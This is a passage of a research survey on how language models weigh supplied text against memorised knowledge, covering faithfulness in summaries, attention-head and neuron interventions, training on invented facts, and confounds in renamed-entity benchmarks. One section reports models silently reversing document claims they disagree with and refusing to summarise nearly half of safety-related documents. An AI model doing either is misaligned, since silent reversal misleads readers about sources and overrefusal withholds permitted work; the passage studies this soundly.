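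SynthWorlds avoids the problem by scoring word overlap. MemoReason uses a model grader, but Tighidet and colleagues found no errors in the 200 judgments they checked. If those were a random sample, the grader's true error rate is probably below about 1.5%, which is too low to explain most of a gap of three to five points.

### Should the document always win?

Faithfulness to the context is easiest to justify in summaries. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the document says, perhaps to criticise it. The document may also be newer than the model's training data, or describe private matters the model could not otherwise know about.

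*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models believe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the agreeing documents faithfully and 66.7% of the disagreeing ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 26.1 points and grew to 40.7 when the model reasoned before writing.

The kind of failure matters as much as the rate. On safety-related documents with claims that models reject, one version of Tulu-3 70B reversed the claim without telling the reader in 46.9% of its summaries. Claude did this in 1.3% of cases, but it refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents. A refusal is unhelpful, but a reversed claim leaves the reader with a false idea of the source. The standard is strict in counting a change from "confirmed" to "claims" as a failure, since many editors would ask for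 that change, but it accepts a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer.

The argument against faithfulness is that documents can be wrong. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) cite the search engine that told users in 2024 to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages. The glue advice came from a forum joke and the rock advice from a satirical article. The argument that a model should follow a document because the user supplied it doesn't apply here, since the search system chose the pages.

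Medical evidence is a harder case. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* replaced the treatments in real clinical trials with invented words, household objects or poisons, and asked nine models what the trials showed. The models mostly answered as if the evidence were sound. One reasoned that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model chose "uncertain" much more often than it did for the real treatments (the average increase was below 13 percentage points for every model). The questions were about what the studies showed, so the answers were faithful to the text, but a doctor would surely have pointed out that a treatment was poisonous. The researchers decline to say where faithfulness should give way to safety.

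An earlier proposal, in *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2024), is "situated faithfulness", in which a model weighs the document against its confidence in its own knowledge. Pham Van and Tran add that the right balance also depends on how often documents are correct in a particular setting. They give 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If *π* is the share of documents that are right, any fixed rule has the expected score

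score = *π* × (score with right documents) + (1 − *π*) × (score with wrong documents)

A model that always repeats the document scores 2*π* − 1, where *π* is the share of documents that are right. A model that always answers from memory, and is right 80% of the time, scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Repeating the document scores higher only if more than 80% of documents are right, so neither rule is best in every case.

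Their own system first has the model write down what it knows about the facts in the context, then weighs that knowledge against the context using a value, *π*, that the user sets. When *π* was set correctly, the system matched or beat every fixed method they tested at each mix of right and wrong documents, but few users would know what value to choose. The system also did not help on questions where the model lacked the knowledge.

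This calculation assumes that the user wants to know what is true of the world. For a summary, a translation or a problem that begins "assume that", the model should be faithful to the text even if the text is false. For a factual question, faithfulness is only a proxy for accuracy, and a poor one when the documents are unreliable. If a benchmark's prompts don't make clear whether the model should follow the text or say what is true, researchers can't fairly count an answer from memory as an error.

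When the request is unclear, a good answer would report what the document says and add that the document appears to be wrong. Qwen2.5-14B sometimes did this in the citation study by Abbas and colleagues.

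## Tracing the choice to training data and to parts of the network

Telling a model which source to use often changes its answer, but it doesn't explain why a model prefers one source when it has no such instruction. Some researchers look for the reason by altering a small part of a trained model's network and checking whether the answer changes. Others train models on text they have written themselves, so they know which facts a model has seen and how often.

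### Every country with every wrong capital

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired about 250 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. A prompt might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for Poland's capital. "London" would be the answer from the text and "Warsaw" the answer from memory.

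Yu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Pythia models. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often each name occurs in its 210 million documents. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave the true capital. Models were also more likely to repeat an obscure false capital, such as Palikir in Micronesia, than a famous one, such as Beijing. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite for people's names, which their model gave more often when the person was famous. Perhaps the results differ because models associate Beijing mainly with being the capital of China, which makes them less likely to name it as the capital of Poland.

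Larger models answered from memory more often, starting with the most frequently mentioned countries. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models and five further kinds of fact, and mostly confirmed this. The rank correlation between a model's size and its rate of memorised answers was 0.53 overall and 0.48 for capitals. The effect of a country's frequency was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Qwen3's developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so it may have learned even rarely mentioned capitals well. But its training data are not public, so Fouilhé and colleagues used general word counts, which may not match those data.

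They also told the models that the capital was *not* the false city. This made Pythia-12B favour the false city 42 percentage points less often but barely affected the 160-million-parameter Pythia. A very small model that appears to follow the text may therefore be doing little more than copying a nearby name.

### Changing one attention head

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that draw information from earlier words. When the model is about to name the capital, one head might retrieve "London" from the false sentence, while another draws on what the model has learned about Poland. The network adds the outputs of its heads and other units and uses the total to score every possible next word.

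Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate what each head contributes to it:

push towards the text = score added to "London" − score added to "Warsaw"

Yu and colleagues call a head an in-context head if its result is consistently positive and a memory head if it is consistently negative. They calculated the result for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B on 200 prompts, then multiplied the output of the most promising heads by various factors to see which had the most effect.

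The best result came from multiplying a single memory head by −0.7. Over the full set of prompts, memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%, and answers from the text rose from 26% to 86%. The share of answers naming neither city must also have fallen, from about 31% to 10%, which accounts for roughly a third of the rise in answers from the text. A factor of zero would switch the head off, so at −0.7 it pushes against the memorised answer, although Yu and colleagues describe the change as turning the head down. The experiment shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally does so.

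Getting the model to answer from memory more often was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because earlier work found that the feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

The head was also specific to places, not a general switch between memory and text. The words it promoted most were largely geographical. When the team repeated the same changes on CounterFact, a dataset that also covers products and people, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from the text, and more that matched neither.

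A head can favour the true answer without retrieving it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reports two such heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. Both attended mainly to the false word in the prompt and lowered its score, which may be easier to learn than raising the score of the true one. Without these heads, the model's rate of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

### Heads that change sides

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended the idea by removing several "memory heads" or "context heads" at once. It reports increases of 44.0% in the use of memory and 38.5% in the use of the text. This approach assumes that a head keeps its role from one prompt to the next.

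Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that it often doesn't. Their dataset, ParaConflict, supplied the single false sentences and fluent passages that Fouilhé and colleagues later compared. Li, Chen and Tong removed heads from Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and measured how the probability of the text's answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised that probability most when the text was a single false sentence.

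| Head (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Coherent false passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads had the opposite effect with the passage. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although under Yu's definition a head is a memory head if removing it makes the model answer from the text more often. The reversal is real under either name. Fouilhé and colleagues say the heads switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, but going from one bare sentence to a whole supporting passage is a considerable change.

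Removing more heads didn't always help either. With coherent passages, Li and colleagues raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12 by changing the best single component and to 0.24 by changing the top three, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A change in an early layer alters what later heads receive, so a head that was useful to change alone may behave differently once others have changed.

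Their remedy, JuICE, uses four examples to identify the heads that have the desired effect in every type of conflict, and uses only those. The model then runs twice on each prompt, first unchanged to record the chosen heads' outputs, and then with scaled copies of those outputs added. According to Li and colleagues, this can almost completely reverse a model's tendency to follow the text, even when the passage is coherent. JuICE makes the answer easier to control, but that doesn't mean each head supports only memory or only the text.

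Fouilhé and colleagues looked at whole layers instead of heads. They translated the network's intermediate state after each layer into scores for the two capitals, as if the model had to answer at that point. In every model family, a clear preference became readable only in the second half of the network, though earlier layers may have done much of the computation that produced it.

### A few neurons that restrain copying

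A neuron is a much smaller unit than a head. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes an unusual group called entropy neurons, which have little direct effect on the score of any particular word. They mainly affect the model's confidence, or how evenly it spreads its probability over possible words.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested a suggestion that these neurons also hold back copying from the text. They gave models false statements such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese", each followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. In Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they fixed 12 entropy neurons in the last layer at their average values so they could no longer respond to the prompt. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

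| Phi-1.5's original answer | Switched to the text's answer: entropy neurons fixed | Switched to the text's answer: random neurons fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From memory | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither source | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The entropy neurons changed more answers than about 99% of the random sets did, so the effect is probably real. But it is small, and most of the answers that changed had matched neither memory nor the text. Of the answers that came from memory, 99.5% stayed the same. Tighidet and colleagues' conclusion that the neurons play a significant role in choosing between memory and text is therefore too strong for this model. Other models showed similar shifts towards the text, from 2% of the relevant cases in Pythia-1.4B to 6.2% in Llama-3-8B. In Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, the neurons differed less clearly from the random sets.

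### Raising a model on invented biographies

Altering attention heads and neurons can show how a network produces its answer, but not why training made it that way. Researchers also usually cannot tell how often a fact appeared in a finished model's training data. They can avoid both problems by inventing the facts and training the model themselves.

Invented biographies are useful for testing recall because no fact in them follows from another. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out that a model can't deduce an invented person's birthplace from where that person studied, so a correct answer shows recall rather than reasoning.

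In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small eight-layer models on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and a field of study. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could recall facts about these people without a text, whether they could read facts about new people from a text, and how they answered questions about people they knew when the text contradicted what they had learned.

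| Training documents | Reads about new people | When text and memory conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each fact appears once | no | keeps to memory |
| Each fact appears twice | yes | follows the text |
| Twice, with 1% errors | 31.5% correct | comes to prefer memory |
| Twice, with 1% errors, some people far more frequent | 84.0% correct | memory for frequent people, text for rare ones |

When a training text first mentions a person's birthplace, the model can only recall or guess it, but if the text repeats the birthplace, the model can copy it from the first mention. Without that repetition, training never rewards the model for looking back, so it doesn't learn to use the text in front of it. If the repetitions never contain errors, copying always works, so the model follows the text even when it contradicts a fact the model remembers with high confidence.

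This changed when Kim and colleagues altered 1% of the facts in the first paragraph but not in the later one, so that copying could be right at most 99% of the time. Once the model's recall became more reliable than that, the model began to rely more on memory than on the text. It also became worse at answering from text about people it had never seen, presumably because it got less and less practice in using the text.

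Making some people more frequent than others largely prevented this loss. The probability of choosing the person at rank *r* was

*P*(*r*) = (1/*r*) / Σ (1/*k*)

where the sum runs over all ranks. The tenth most frequent person therefore came up a tenth as often as the first. The model learned the frequent people well but kept meeting rare ones, for whom it still needed the text. For rare people it sometimes preferred the text even when it could have recalled the fact. Skewed frequency alone wasn't enough, because without errors the models mostly followed the text regardless of confidence.

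This explains a pattern that earlier experiments had only observed. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on worse passages answered from memory more often. In both cases, the model had learned from its training text how much to rely on the passage it was given.

Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training. The model learned to use the text before it learned to recall facts, and when the two conflicted, its answers shifted over training from the text towards memory. They could not vary Pythia's training data, so the result is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

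Training Pythia-6.9B to follow instructions reduced the share of conflicts it answered from memory from 86.8% to 18.3%, and Olmo-7B's share fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. Fouilhé and colleagues found that further training lowered memorised answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised them by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Mistral's Ministral-3. Instruction training apparently has no fixed effect on the choice, and what the training examples reward probably matters more. Kim and colleagues strengthened the preference for memory in their own small models by including more errors in this later training, and weakened it by including none.

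### FictionalQA and what it means to know a fact

Unlike real training text, the biographies are formulaic. So for *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about them as news articles, blog posts, social media feeds, encyclopaedia entries and corporate documents. GPT-4o also wrote questions about each document, and the team used only those it couldn't answer without seeing the document.

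They then continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. With 50% or 100% fiction, the models memorised the wording but showed no sign of learning facts they could use elsewhere. With 5%, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose even though they had trained only on the documents. Larger models improved more.

The models improved least on the questions when trained on the fact sheets from which GPT-4o had written the documents, even though they learned the sheets almost perfectly. Each sheet outlines the people, places and details of an event. The sheets may have helped least because their wording lacked variety, or because there were far fewer sheets than documents, so the models reread each one more often. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

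Accuracy also rose on events the team had held back from training, and by only slightly less than on the events the models had read about. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's fiction tends to contain, or the invented events may overlap. If, for example, accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the events in the training text and from 40% to 55% on the others, only about 5 of the 20 points would reflect knowledge of the particular events. A researcher who plants facts in a model needs to compare them with held-back facts, even though the facts are invented.

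Recall is also a limited measure of how well a model knows a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned a fact from repetitions of one statement and could recall and rephrase it, but did much worse on questions that required applying it or combining it with something else. More repetition did not consistently help. Training on 24 varied questions that asked only for the fact or a paraphrase cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. Conflict experiments that check memory with one closed-book question would count the fact as known after either kind of training.

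### Putting the future in the weights or in the prompt

Planting a false fact about the real world creates another difficulty, because it contradicts related facts the model has already learned. For example, placing the United Kingdom in Oceania conflicts with what the model has learned about British teams in European football. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on changed facts whose subject and original answer often occur together on Wikipedia. The model then answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly.

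Their alternative, ParallelEvents, contains 41 networks of invented events set from 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. Language models generated the events, and people edited about 35% of the entities and checked the events for consistency. For example, a typhoon's wind speed has to match its severity, and no two disasters can strike the same place at once. Some real names remain, but the new facts mostly add to what a tested model knows instead of contradicting it.

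A researcher can put such a fact either in the model's weights or in its prompt and compare the results, which is impossible with a fact the model already knows. Zheng and colleagues did this with 542 facts. To put the facts in the weights, they used SYNAPSE, which trains the model on synthetic news articles and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares SYNAPSE with prompts that contain the new facts.

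| Accuracy on all questions | Facts in the prompt | Facts trained into the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.7% | 79.1% |

The totals combine opposite results on different kinds of questions. On questions about a single fact, prompting reached 90.9% and did better than training. In about 64% of the cases where prompting did better, the answer was a number, such as an exact wind speed. The trained models had learned roughly what happened but not the precise figures, and giving them ten retrieved facts fixed this.

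Prompting reached only 32.7% accuracy on questions about an event's consequences. These questions ask about trends that the facts don't state, such as a disaster's effect on the local economy. The prompted models declined to answer in 44.1% of cases, which counted as an error but could be reasonable when the supplied facts don't settle the question. SYNAPSE trains the model on other questions about consequences and penalises it for declining when it should answer, so much of its advantage may come from learning what kind of answer scores well. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles and questions did not beat prompting, so storing a fact in the weights is not an advantage in itself.

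Prompting scores also fell more as the number of new facts grew. When the number rose from 542 to 1,536, SYNAPSE's score on the questions about consequences fell by 1.2%, while the scores of the three best other methods fell by 10.1% on average.

### Pretraining without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from learning facts by replacing the names in its training text with markers such as "PERSON184", much as Hermann and colleagues had done for their reading test in 2015. A name keeps the same marker throughout a document but gets a new one in the next, so the model can't connect information about the same person across documents. They left dates and numbers unchanged.

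The team trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. Both models in a pair had the same design and training documents, but the names were removed from one model's copy. When the model trained without names is tested, software hides the names in the question and text, then puts them back into the answer. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter pair's results on LAMA, a test of simple facts, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

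| Accuracy | Trained with names | Trained without names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA, closed-book | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| LAMA, with text | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with text | 50.5% | 53.9% |

The model would get low closed-book scores even if it had learned some facts, because the names in the questions are hidden too, and nobody could say where "PERSON1" was born. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless take the scores as confirmation that the model learned few facts. Some facts probably did slip through, because the software missed 10% to 13% of names, although the team thinks these were mostly rare ones.

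The model did slightly better with a text, even though it had memorized less. The gain was larger with passages from a search system, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7 for its twin. It also declined to answer more often (19% of the time instead of 11%). Less interference from memory could explain the gains. A marker may also be easier to find and copy than a name, and it shows whether it stands for a person or a place. Cohen and colleagues report that the pattern held when they varied how they hid names at test time, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

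Memory can't be the only explanation, however. The 1.7-billion-parameter nameless model also gained 5.7 points on PIQA, a test of common sense about everyday objects, where knowledge of famous people is unlikely to interfere. Perhaps a model that doesn't have to learn names has more capacity left for other things.

### From small models to large ones

Experimenters who control a model's training can be sure that it has never read a fact, or has read it exactly five times, which a closed-book test on the finished model can't show. They can also change one property of the text and train again, which is how Kim and colleagues could say that the errors caused the shift towards memory.

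The control isn't perfect when the facts are added to an existing model. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) showed in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* that a newly learned fact can surface in answers about unrelated things. The model can also lose old knowledge. After Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on their future events alone, its accuracy on PopQA fell from 33.0% to 26.8%. Mixing in general training examples raised it to 31.1%.

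*LMEnt* (2025) is a compromise between training a model on invented facts and studying a finished model whose training data is unknown. Its developers trained models on real text in which they had marked every mention of each entity, including mentions that use different wording. Researchers can then look up which training passages mention the Buffalo Bills, for example.

Some small-model results apply to current assistants better than others. The finding that models keep more firmly to facts they know better has held up fairly well. Kim and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in tiny models, and Jeripity Venkata found that five large ones, including GPT-5.5, resisted a false sentence more often when its subject was famous. Qwen3-32B is a counterexample for country names. MemoReason found no sign that replacing common names hurt accuracy more than replacing rare ones, although that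 test did not contradict facts about a known person.

The precise figures are unlikely to transfer to other settings. An error rate of 1% was enough to change the preference of an eight-layer model trained only on text about 50,000 people's birthplaces and studies, but web text contains many kinds of error at once. Cohen and colleagues trained on at most 20 billion tokens, and Qwen3's developers report using about 1,800 times as many. The findings about individual heads are even less likely to transfer, since the memory head in Pythia-1.4B didn't work for other kinds of fact in the same model.

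## What else changes when names change

A model that scores lower on a renamed text has lost the help of its memory, but other factors may also have lowered its score. As in the first section, the gap between real-named and renamed scores is *M* + *D*, where *M* is the contribution of memory and *D* is everything else. Seven things can contribute to *D* or hide part of *M*. In the table, "too large" means the gap overstates memory's contribution, and "too small" means the gap understates it.

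| Rival explanation | Effect on the gap | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two versions use different questions | Either way | Use the same questions and passages, changing only the names |
| Invented names are rare or split into many tokens | Too large | Match names for token count, or use real but obscure names |
| The model recognises the original | Too small if the remembered answer still fits, too large if it is now wrong | Have a separate model guess the subject, and report recognised texts separately |
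| Replacement breaks the text's consistency | Too large if the renamed text is the copy, too small if the real-named one is | Write rules for the replacements, and have people answer both versions |
| The text looks like fiction or a test | Unknown | Describe both versions to the model in the same way |
| The model never knew the fact | Too small | Ask each question closed-book first |
| A real-named question has several true answers and only one counts | Too small | Accept every answer that the text supports |

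Distractor plausibility and biased graders, which earlier sections covered, can also distort a comparison.

### Comparing different questions

Several benchmarks use invented content without a matched real version. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) built *RepliQA* from documents that people wrote about imaginary events. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used generated news events in *NeoQA*, partly to see whether models answer from memory when the documents lack the answer. By contrast, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared scores on factual and altered passages in *CofCA*, a benchmark of multi-hop questions.

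Tighidet and colleagues criticise CofCA for its unmatched passages and questions, which could by themselves produce a gap between scores on the real-named and renamed sets. For example, suppose a model with no relevant memories answers 80% of two-step questions and 60% of four-step questions correctly. If three quarters of the real-named questions have two steps and the rest have four, it scores 75% on that set. If only a quarter of the renamed questions have two steps, it scores 65% on those, and the 10-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions.

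The objection shows only that the CofCA gap could have this cause. (In one place, apparently by mistake, the MemoReason appendix directs the criticism at *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a different paper whose first author is also called Wu.) The objection to RepliQA is that its developers compared it with a separate factual benchmark. This objection doesn't affect NeoQA's own question about missing evidence, but it would apply to subtracting a NeoQA score from a score on real news.

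Tighidet and colleagues point out that rewriting a passage from scratch can move the evidence or change the steps needed to reach the answer, even when the question stays the same. Templates avoid this because every sentence stays in place, but the replacements can still make a sentence harder to read.

### Names that are harder to read and repeat

A familiar name such as "London" is usually a single token, while an invented one such as "Velanthor" probably takes several. The model then has to combine those tokens when it reads the name and reproduce them in order when it answers. It has also learned much less about how such a name is used in a sentence.

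In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested how new names affected an earlier generation of models. They replaced names with others from the same test set, with common names, and with arbitrary strings. The models did worse on all five datasets, especially those in which software had matched the passages to the questions. Such passages don't always support the answer, so the models may have been relying partly on memory. But SpanBERT, a model trained to fill in whole missing phrases, lost less accuracy than RoBERTa, although the two were about equally accurate with the original names. Some of the loss therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained to process names.

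A new name's effect depends on more than its token count. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) replaced the names of relations in logic problems with random strings such as "ckxovsaq". ChatGPT often had to read these letter by letter, and its deductions got worse. Meaningless single-token labels caused similar trouble, because the model often treated them as typing errors. Plain labels such as "r1" worked better than either. A model may also give a meaning to a name that has none. In one printed answer, ChatGPT treated the random strings as if they meant "friend" and "outgoing", meanings it had apparently invented.

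In MemoReason, scores on extractive questions, which only ask for a stated fact, fell by an average of 5.5 points when renaming changed the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they fell by only 1.5 points, although the rest of the document was just as unfamiliar. If new names mainly made facts harder to find, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts. The difficulty seems to arise when the model must give a new answer. It might misspell an invented name, for example, or the replacement might have made the official answer wrong. Separate results for names and numbers would help to decide between these explanations.

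Neither SynthWorlds nor MemoReason matched its invented names to the originals by token count. Both used pronounceable names, which probably makes the problem milder than it is with random strings.

### How much difficulty does a disguise add?

Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, changed the spelling of puzzles instead of the names in them. They used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver works out the rules and translates something new. A model that already knows the language can answer without working out the rules.

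To prevent this, the team replaced letters and letter combinations throughout the foreign text and removed the name of the language. They left the names of people, deities and sacred places alone. Random replacement would have ruined many puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" after *e* or *i* and "-suz" after *o* or *u*, with two more forms for the other vowels. A solver can discover this rule only if the replacements preserve these vowel groups. The team therefore wrote a separate set of replacement rules for every problem and produced up to six disguised versions of each.

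Khouja and colleagues report that the best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the disguised ones. Some of the drop clearly occurs because the disguise keeps models from using what they already know of the languages. When the team removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. For example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without that information.

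Memory of published answers can't fully explain the drop in scores. Khouja and colleagues also obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online, so the models can't have memorised the solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score still fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on these, and GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.09, though five problems are too few for a precise estimate.

The loss was also larger for widely spoken languages, at least on the harder problems. Scores on Japanese, Finnish and Italian puzzles fell by almost 0.6. This pattern is consistent with models using knowledge of the language, but it doesn't rule out an effect of tokens, because tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) also handle common languages best.

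Khouja and colleagues tested the token explanation on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model. They split the puzzle text into smaller pieces, so the original spelling no longer had the advantage of familiar tokens.

| How the puzzle text was split | Original spelling | Disguised spelling | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normally | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
| With a dash between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
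| Into single letters | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

They conclude that tokens alone don't explain the loss, since splitting the text differently never improved a score. But splitting both versions the same way did narrow the gap between them, as it should if tokens were part of the cause. This result is still hard to interpret, because splitting the text into single letters may also stop the model from recognising the language, which would remove any help from memory. The scores are also close to zero, and the unusual splitting produced more answers that the software couldn't process (about 290 out of 10,765, compared with 32).

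### The human comparison

People who have never encountered a language can't answer questions about it from memory, so their results offer another way to measure how much difficulty the disguise adds. Khouja and colleagues gave each of 172 university graduates who spoke only English one of six easy problems, half in the original spelling and half in a disguised one. The table compares their results with those of the models, for which the paper gives two different sets of figures on the same six problems.

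| | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 |
| Models, according to the main text | 45% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Models, according to the appendix | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 |

The appendix states that the models' scores dropped about twice as much as people's, but this is true only of the appendix's own figures. With the main text's figures, the human drop is two thirds the size of the models' drop. People lost a larger share of their original score than the models did (26% compared with 19%). The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of model scores.

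The human estimate is also imprecise. A regression that accounted for differences between problems estimated the loss at 5.8 points (standard error about 3.1, p = 0.059), so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12 points. A different test gave a p-value of 0.041, but it was one-sided, testing only for a loss. On two of the six problems, people did better with the disguise.

Most participants struggled anyway, even though the problems were meant for children aged 10 to 14. Only half scored better than guessing. Those with disguised puzzles spent somewhat less time on them, so they may have given up sooner. Two Olympiad medallists confirmed that the same steps still led to the solution, though one thought the disguise made the problems slightly harder. The disguise could also take away a little knowledge that was useful to English speakers. For instance, knowing "population"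 and "urban" could help them with the Latin words in the puzzle about Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy.

The trial is therefore a reason to expect some added difficulty, but it doesn't provide an amount to subtract from a model's gap. Models read tokens rather than letters, so the same disguise may affect them more or less than it affects people. Renaming a few people and towns in ordinary English is also a much lighter change than respelling a whole language.

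Some disguises add steps to the task. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewrote logic puzzles in less direct forms and found average drops in score of 41% to 49% across four tasks. In one example, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 became Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, so the solver must decode the planets before using the numbers. The solver may also make a mistake from memory, because Jupiter is really the fifth planet and Saturn the sixth. A large drop on a puzzle like this is therefore weak evidence of how much of the original score came from recall.

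### Checking that the model understood the change

A model that fails an altered task may not have understood the alteration. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules, and checked for this problem with an easier question about the same rule. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 = 100. The check asked which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). A model that gets this wrong hasn't grasped the base, so its errors in addition reveal little about its ability to add. GPT-4 did worse on changed tasks even where it passed the check.

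Renaming changes no rules, so the matching check for a renamed document would be a simple lookup. Before asking how many years passed between two events, a researcher could ask for each date. MemoReason's extractive questions come close to this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 99.0% of those with changed answers right in the original documents and 95.9% in the renamed ones. Suppose that a reasoning question needs two such facts and that errors on them are independent. The chance of getting both facts right would then fall from

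0.990² ≈ 98.0% to 0.959² ≈ 92.0%

That is a loss of 6.0 points before any reasoning takes place, compared with the 7.8 points Claude actually lost on reasoning questions with changed answers. The same calculation gives a loss of 15.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B, which actually lost 8.0, and 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which actually lost 6.6. The assumption is clearly too crude to separate reading errors from reasoning errors, but it shows how a small reading problem can look like a larger reasoning problem. Asking for the component facts alongside each reasoning question would show how often this happens.

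Passing an easy check eliminates confusion about the rules as an explanation for errors, but an unfamiliar task is still harder than a familiar one. Someone who can name the number after 18 in base 9 may still add slowly and make mistakes from lack of practice.

### Texts that are recognisable, inconsistent or obviously fictional

If a model recognises the original behind a new name, the measured gap can be too small or too large. Remembered durations are still correct in SynthWorlds, so a model that recognised a renamed person could use them, which would raise the renamed score and narrow the gap. In MemoReason, many durations change, so recognition can lead to a wrong answer, which would widen the gap.

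Removing names and years doesn't remove every clue. In the renamed copy, the date a president took office changes from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2048, which keeps the day and month of inauguration day in the United States. Gu and colleagues found that models scored at most 1.8 out of 100 on renamed questions without the pages, so the questions alone don't identify the originals. The pages contain many more clues, and this closed-book test can't show what a model recognises after reading them.

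MemoReason's low shortcut rates don't rule out recognition either, because they can't detect cases where recognition helped a model reach a correct answer. A model's written reasoning gives a little more evidence. MemoReason prints the full reasoning of OLMo-3-7B-Think about Velanthor, the invented country that resembles France. The model finds the two dates in the text and subtracts them without mentioning France. One example proves little, but searching all the reasoning for the original names would be easy, much like counting outside entities in SynthWorlds.

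Inconsistent replacements normally make the altered version harder. If an annotator replaces a country but forgets the word for its people, a reader has to guess that the two belong together. MemoReason links such words so that they change together. Even consistent numbers can be harder to work with. Tighidet and colleagues cite research connecting a model's arithmetic to how often numbers occur in its training data, and other research in which accuracy fell on numbers outside the usual range. They keep their replacements close to the original values, which addresses the range problem but not the frequency one.

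A consistent text can still look invented. SynthWorlds shifts dates forward by 39 years, so any event after 1986 falls in 2026 or later, which was still the future when the benchmark came out in 2025. A page might describe a film from 2030 in the past tense. A model could treat the page as fiction and rely on it more carefully, or treat it as unreliable and decline to answer, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

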